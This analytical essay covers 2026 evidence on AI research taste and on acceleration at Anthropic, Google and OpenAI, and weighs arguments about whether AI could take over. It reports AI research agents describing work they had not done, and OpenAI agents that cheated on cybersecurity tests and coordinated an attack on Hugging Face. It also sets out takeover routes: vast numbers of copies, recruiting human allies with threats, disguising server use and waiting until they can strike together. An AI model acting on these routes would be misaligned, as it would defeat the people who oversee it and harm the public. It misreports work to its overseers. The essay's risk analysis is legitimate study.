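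Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored close to chance on this one. With only 92 pairs, luck alone can move a score by about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The results do suggest that models' progress on general benchmarks hasn't made them much better at predicting what these researchers prefer.

The researchers' preferences may not be right. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. A system with better judgement than the researchers would also sometimes disagree with them and lose marks for it. The test can therefore detect poor judgement more easily than superhuman judgement.

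*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, then judged the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote against the papers that each area's whole research community published in 2026. As a group, the proposals drew on as wide a range of earlier work as the communities did and took up the same tasks and general methods, but they rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

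Experts who reviewed the work without knowing its origin rated AI proposals below the 2026 papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper scored lowest, so the experts did not generally regard them as missed opportunities. The comparison somewhat favours people, because researchers publish an idea only after making it work well enough, and the ideas they abandoned are not included. Experts may also undervalue unfamiliar ideas. Even so, the result is fairly strong evidence against the view that models can already identify good directions that whole fields overlook.

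### Choosing the next experiment

Models do better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research. Each participant designed an experiment, examined the result and decided what to try next. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing for its experiments has a multiplier of two.

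Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 43% of the experimental computing that the best expert attempt used. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as a person's. At least two experts tried each task and only the best attempt counted, so the model beat a slightly higher standard than one typical expert. But the experts didn't work as a team, and eight tasks are too few to show how far the advantage extends.

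In medicinal chemistry, researchers also have to decide which compound to try next. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a test of 99 problems from published research. Most of the problems give a model only what the chemists knew at some earlier point. In one, the model must predict how three related compounds will behave in cells and how fast liver enzymes will break them down. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available marks, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. Because the predictions are marked against laboratory measurements, a model could in principle show better judgement than any chemist, which isn't possible on *TASTE*.

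These results suggest that AI models have better tactical than strategic taste. One likely reason is that models have much more feedback to learn from when choosing experiments than when choosing research directions. An experiment gives a result within hours, but the value of a research direction may take years to become clear.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and the evaluators hold them to the standard they expect of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October results with an average of 65%.

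In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Many of the weaknesses were at the meta-level. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A system with that preference will struggle to improve by comparing drafts, because it will sometimes reject the better one.

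On longer projects, AI systems have skipped some of the work. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems 15 open problems that specialists from American national laboratories prepared, in areas such as plasma physics and materials science. The systems had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. None of their 135 papers met all the requirements, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because the system described work that it hadn't done.

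Extra time didn't help. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours on each problem and did poorly, while top-ranked GPT-6 Astra spent a median of 1.3 hours. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its first place deserves some suspicion. Human scientists always agreed with its judgments of research direction, but agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

### Carrying out research tasks unaided

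AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their own researchers use AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

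Doubling an agent's success rate on single tasks more than doubles its success rate on projects made up of several tasks. If a project consists of five such tasks with equal and independent chances of success, an agent with a 23% success rate per task would finish it unaided about once in 1,550 attempts, and one with a 46% rate about once in 49. The second agent would still be too unreliable to run the project alone, but if people stepped in after each failure, it could do almost half of the work.

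Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts of imminent superintelligence overestimate AI's pace. Many of these forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizons, but he finds that the tasks AI can reliably finish inside the companies are much shorter than the extrapolations imply. At 80% reliability, the gap grew between June and October. He thinks benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of everyday research, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is still rapid progress.

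According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released to do so. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework described that threshold as equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could therefore meet the threshold by speeding up a laboratory's work, even if it could not run the laboratory itself.

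When success is easy to measure, AI agents can already find better methods than individual experts suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. It would have been harder to beat the researchers if they had spent months testing and combining their ideas. People had also already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier study of how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, and people chose that problem too.

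### Algorithms that AI has designed

A new algorithm is easier to evaluate than most research, because anyone can run it. Alexander Novikov and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method previously known for such matrices applied Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice and needed 49.

The new method saves one multiplication in 49, or about 2%. Programmers can treat a larger matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and split each block in the same way, saving 2% at every level. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has five levels, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications.

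AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, which write its programs. It found a faster version of a calculation used in that training, which cut the total training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 gains of this size. To match the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI would have to find about 110 of them a year, or two a week. A system that can run thousands of experiments at once could conceivably do this, provided the gains don't become much harder to find.

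Reinforcement learning programs improve by trial and error, and researchers usually design the rule that turns experience into better behaviour. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network to supply that rule, using the experience of many agents in many simulated environments. The resulting rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on tasks that weren't used to discover it.

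In both projects, people chose the goal, wrote the scoring code and decided what form a solution could take. Within those limits, AI has clearly designed methods that experts had missed, in one case for over 50 years. There is much less evidence that AI can invent concepts. People still supplied the starting ideas for the Riemann proof, and in Aryal's comparison, AI-written proofs made less use of reusable intermediate results than human proofs did.

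### Twice the pace at Anthropic

If AI has improved its own development enough, overall progress should be noticeably faster. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data over 11 weeks. They also held about 15 interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

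METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

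The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's confidence that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the finding.

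Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. One measure in *TasteVal* shows no acceleration. Models' final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, though this measure doesn't account for how much computing the models used.

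In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and even if the figure were accurate, the company's overall pace might only have doubled. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled how much research speeds up overall when coding gets faster but other work is the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a 40-hour week and AI makes it 12 times faster, the same work takes 21.7 hours, so overall progress is 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the pace, unless researchers found ways to replace some of the other work with more code.

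METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this. If its estimate is right, research ability at Anthropic rose faster than difficulty over the past year, as in the faster of the two cases above, but one year is too short to tell whether that will continue.

### Google's steady pace

In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of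 the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

These accounts conflict less than they first seem to. AI can contribute a lot even when the pace of progress is steady. If each advance is 25% harder than the last and AI makes researchers 25% more productive, the pace stays the same, but it would have fallen without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing models that came after the October data, and a company's leaders have reasons to talk up its progress.

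The companies also differ. METR's analysis of Anthropic included unreleased models, and thezvi points out that the public ones alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump. OpenAI's figure instead measures the tasks agents finish without help, which can rise even if agents still fail the tasks that hold up progress. It can therefore be true of 2026 that Anthropic is progressing faster, Google is progressing steadily, and OpenAI's agents fail more than half of their medium-length tasks.

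### Comparing AI with a research community

None of these companies' figures compares AI with a research community. METR compared the pace of Anthropic's staff using current AI with the company's earlier pace, when staff already had weaker models. Staff told METR that most progress comes from people working with AI's help and that fully autonomous contributions are still limited. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. AI would still clearly fail the redundancy test in AI research, because removing the researchers would make the results worse.

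*IdeaTaste* comes closest to comparing AI with a research community, but it compares proposals with finished papers and relies on experts to guess which proposals would succeed. A fairer experiment would collect proposals from models and from a research field on the same date, choose some at random from each, and give them all the same budget. The same mix of people and AI agents would carry out every project without knowing where it came from, and judges would rate the results a year or two later.

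That would separate skill at choosing problems from skill at solving them, and show whether people still add anything to the choice. If the best results from a mixed pool of human and AI proposals were no better than those from an equally large pool of AI proposals alone, researchers' judgement about which problems to choose would be redundant, at least for projects short enough to test.

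## Whether a catastrophe requires surpassing all of humanity

Even a system that made every AI researcher redundant might not be able to take control of the world, because it would face opposition that research doesn't involve. People would resist a takeover with armies, laws and their control of the electricity supply. But humanity never acts as one well-coordinated group, so a system might overpower it without matching what such a group could do. Most of the arguments on both sides address only whether an AI system would succeed if it tried to take control.

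### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that human-level AI could be enough to defeat humanity. He imagined a system that can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, but no better. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky used estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the computing power used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. In his scenario, the copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

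Three hundred million copies working for a year would do 1,500 times as many person-years of work as the 20,000 experts in Genewein and colleagues' collective baseline. On work that is easy to divide, they might surpass that baseline even if no copy was better than a person. Karnofsky's argument therefore shows that the copies needn't be individually superhuman to win, but it doesn't quite show that they could win without outdoing large groups of people.

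The lack of unity among people is a better reason to think that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without surpassing all of humanity. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and would very probably have lost to a united population. He took the Aztec capital two years later because tens of thousands of local people who resented Aztec rule fought on his side, and because smallpox had killed many of the defenders. An AI system could similarly offer one government help against another. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later.

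He also answers the objection that people could switch off the servers. He accepts that this would make a takeover harder, since an obvious rebellion would let people attack the few places that house most of the servers. The copies would first need either property that allies could rent for them or a way to make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. He compares them to people planning a revolution, who mostly behave themselves until they see a chance to win together. But the copies would also need power stations and chip factories, which people run. If they attacked before they had enough robots to replace those people, they might win and then be unable to keep themselves running.

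Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could dominate. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power protects people only if the AI systems stay loyal to their owners. If the systems side with each other, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with those of people.

His argument therefore depends heavily on whether the copies would cooperate. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents, which were trying to cheat on cybersecurity tests, delegated work to each other and sometimes sacrificed themselves for the group's goals. The incident shows that agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes, but it is weak evidence that systems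 from rival companies would cooperate, because these agents all came from one company and were working on the same tests.

### A few decisive abilities

A catastrophe might also require a system to surpass humanity in only a few areas. Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) sets out to refute Bostrom, but it implies that a system could be dangerous with even fewer superhuman abilities. It argues that an intelligence explosion requires superiority only in the tasks involved in improving intelligence, so the phrase "virtually all domains" is broader than Bostrom's argument needs.

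Cryptography shows how much one ability could matter. Much of the internet's security relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Someone with a fast method for doing this could read private messages and forge the digital signatures that computers use to check that a software update is genuine. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* reports that Scott Aaronson says he has "specific information" that AI companies are withholding major but harmless cryptographic results. He also takes seriously rumours that they have found dangerous ones.

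These are second-hand reports, and the dangerous results may not exist. But an AI system that secretly found such a method would have a large advantage over everyone else, even if it was worse than people at most jobs. The advantage would last until people noticed and switched to other kinds of encryption, and switching could take years for equipment such as power-station controls.

### How much power intelligence brings

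Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that being cleverer than any individual would let an AI system overpower society. She notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She thinks people who expect a somewhat superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do, which in this case differ by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

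She makes an exception for work that depends on the few best people. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. If adding people doesn't help, humanity as a whole can't solve it either, so an AI slightly better than the best mathematician would surpass humanity as a whole at this work. This may be true of breaking codes, but it isn't true of building and deploying weapons.

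Grace also questions how much power intelligence brings. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, and an AI system might have none of these. If it works for a company, the company keeps the income and customers get most of the benefit, which would limit the AI's power but not its owners'.

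Grace's comparisons with people are weaker evidence than they seem, because clever people can't copy themselves as an AI system could. Several hundred million copies of a system would outnumber the Manhattan Project's workforce by thousands to one. Grace also writes that society-level achievements need a society-scale system, and she thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing existing knowledge.

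The disagreement is then largely about how much thinking AI does in total and how quickly that grows. She describes a possible future in which AI takes several decades to reach the point of doing most of the world's cognitive work, so people gain long experience of dealing with its attempts to seize power. But if AI did a thousandth as much thinking as people do, and that amount grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate effective computing power does, AI would catch up in three years, or somewhat later if better systems need more computation per copy.

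Grace also points out that similar reasoning implies that large companies should already have destroyed humanity, since they pursue their own goals and can do far more than any individual. One difference is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. A company staffed by copies of one AI system might lack that protection. Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but sees no grounds for calling disaster overwhelmingly likely.

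### Human leaders with AI engineers

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman object that people would use AI to compete with AI. They distinguish short-term AI, which produces work that people can judge on its merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from long-term AI, which pursues its own plans over years. They argue that the relevant contest is between long-term AI and people who have short-term AI to help them. For example, they imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

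Barak and Edelman expect the human executive to do about as well, because long-range plans run into chaos. Beyond some point, better analysis barely improves predictions, so a brilliant plan with many branches has little advantage over a sensible one. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations. Doctors were about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees were only 0.85 above and mayors 0.6 above. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

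But the same figures also suggest that intelligence helps at least somewhat in getting or doing such jobs, even if other qualities matter more. Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, while heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6 above.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long-range planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of 100-step attempts avoid every dead end, so the system rarely gets a useful reward. Since 2022, AI agents have become much better at tasks that take hours, which shows that training can overcome some of this difficulty. Training is harder for schemes that last for years, because developers can't run millions of them for practice.

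One reader of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* replied that an AI would need to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so the essay would have to show that all such strategies fail. This sets too high a standard for a claim about what is likely. A more serious objection comes from a commenter on the Alignment Forum version, who thinks the essay concentrates on whether AI plans better over the long term and neglects other routes to disaster, such as deceptive alignment. A system that happened to acquire a long-term goal during training would have a reason to do well on every short task, because training would change that goal if it did badly. Its developers might then believe they had built a harmless short-term tool.

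If that happened widely, people couldn't count on their AI engineers. Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat a well-equipped civilisation in this way, since he expects the danger to be greatest if the systems that people rely on for help join the others. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore works best if developers can verify that their tools have no hidden aims.

### Adding one more danger to 3,000

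In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that researchers should worry less about how intelligent a system is and more about what it controls. An intelligence can't hurt anyone unless it controls something that acts on the world, such as weapons, laboratories or communications. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he commanded a security service that killed a million people in two years. Sotos thinks people using narrow software will be able to cause a catastrophe, most likely with an engineered disease, before a superintelligence exists.

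He supports this with a simple model. If N people could each end civilisation, and each has a small probability P of doing so in any year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about

0.69 / (N × P) years.

The table uses Sotos's probability of one in a million per person. The last column applies the same formula to an AI system with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which Sotos chose as a generous allowance for a very hostile system.

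| People able to end civilisation | Median survival without the AI | Effect of an AI no more dangerous than one person | Median survival with the 5% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days less | About 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | Under 7 hours less | About 9 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | About 11 minutes less | About 3 years |

The superintelligence is unimportant in the third column. In the last column it matters a great deal, unless very many people can already cause a collapse. Sotos thinks that may be the case, and bases his figure of 180,000 such people on the number of scientists who published regularly on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. With that many people able to cause a collapse, civilisation would have had only about a 39% chance of lasting from August 2021, when he published the paper, to December 2026. Its survival is mild evidence that he was too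 pessimistic about their number or their intentions.

The model also treats every danger as independent, though a capable AI system could make many more people dangerous by giving them expert help. AI would then be responsible for much of the risk that the model assigns to people. Sotos expected such help to come from narrow programs, but Mother Jones describes advanced hacking and virus-design skills as signs that more general AI may be arriving.

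The damage may differ too. Survivors of a pandemic could rebuild, whereas an AI system that had taken control could stop them.

Sotos's practical advice is sounder than his ranking of the dangers. Restricting access to weapons and dangerous biological materials makes a disaster harder for both people and AI to cause. He also notes that even a brilliant plan may need physical things that take time to produce, which gives people a chance to stop it.

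### Ahead in search, in strategy or at the meta-level

These writers don't discuss search, strategy (meaning search strategy) and meta-level ability separately, but their arguments imply different predictions for each.

| The system is ahead of humanity in | Karnofsky | Grace | Barak and Edelman | Sotos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | Dangerous if it is also human-level at other work and runs in huge numbers | People use it as a tool, so it gains little power | A useful short-term tool | Already dangerous in the hands of hostile people |
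| Search and strategy | More dangerous, because each copy does better research | Depends on its total amount of thinking, and on its money, allies and rights | Better engineers, but little advantage in long-range plans | Adds to a risk that people already create |
| Search, strategy and the meta-level | Numbers and technology grow quickly, and people lose if the copies unite | Serious if improvement is fast, which she doubts | Hardware and data limit the gains, and people's tools improve too | New weapons become possible, but older ones may be enough |

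Sotos is most worried about a system that is ahead only in search, because he assumes that someone will misuse it. For the other three, the largest change comes with meta-level ability. Grace, Barak and Edelman assume that people will have tools nearly as good as the AI they face. That is reasonable while companies release their systems soon after building them, but it would fail if one company's system improved itself in private long enough to leave everyone else's tools far behind.

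### The Riemann proof as a warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an early warning that dangerously advanced AI may be close. In a post quoted by thezvi, he says he expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI. He compares the situation to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium isn't an immediate danger, but the same process could soon produce material that is.

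Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a similar conclusion. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* reports his view that AI research is intellectually easier than the Riemann hypothesis, and that what AI still lacks is specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He notes that OpenAI's o3 model did very well on a hard school mathematics contest in December 2024, and that AI became strong at programming and hacking over the next two years. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he thinks a lack of raw intelligence never held models back in those areas.

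The precedent only partly supports Wang, because programs are also fairly easy to test. Tasks that are hard for people aren't always the hardest for machines. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who noted that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Critics answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of other experience, and that self-driving taxis already carry customers.

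Understanding AI suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models might prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Defector expects AI's advantage to weaken in fields that depend more on experiment. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* adds that economies, unlike prime numbers, react to forecasts. If India's central bank warns that inflation will persist, lenders may tighten credit before the bank raises interest rates, changing the outcome the bank predicted.

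These are good reasons not to treat the proof as evidence that AI surpasses humanity at everything. They are weaker replies to Yudkowsky, whose argument depends on AI's skill extending to AI research, not to driving, weddings or economic forecasts. The evidence on AI research is mixed. Models can match or beat experts at choosing the next experiment but are barely better than chance at judging research proposals. The proof also depended on Alpöge's choice of approach, so it is better evidence of what people and AI can do together than of what AI would do alone.

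Skill at formal proof could also help people defend themselves. Barak and Edelman suggested in 2022 that people using AI with short-term goals could write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. If a proof rules out a kind of flaw, no hacker, however intelligent, can exploit it. But such proofs cover only the properties people thought to specify, and they don't stop an AI system from persuading an employee to hand over a password.
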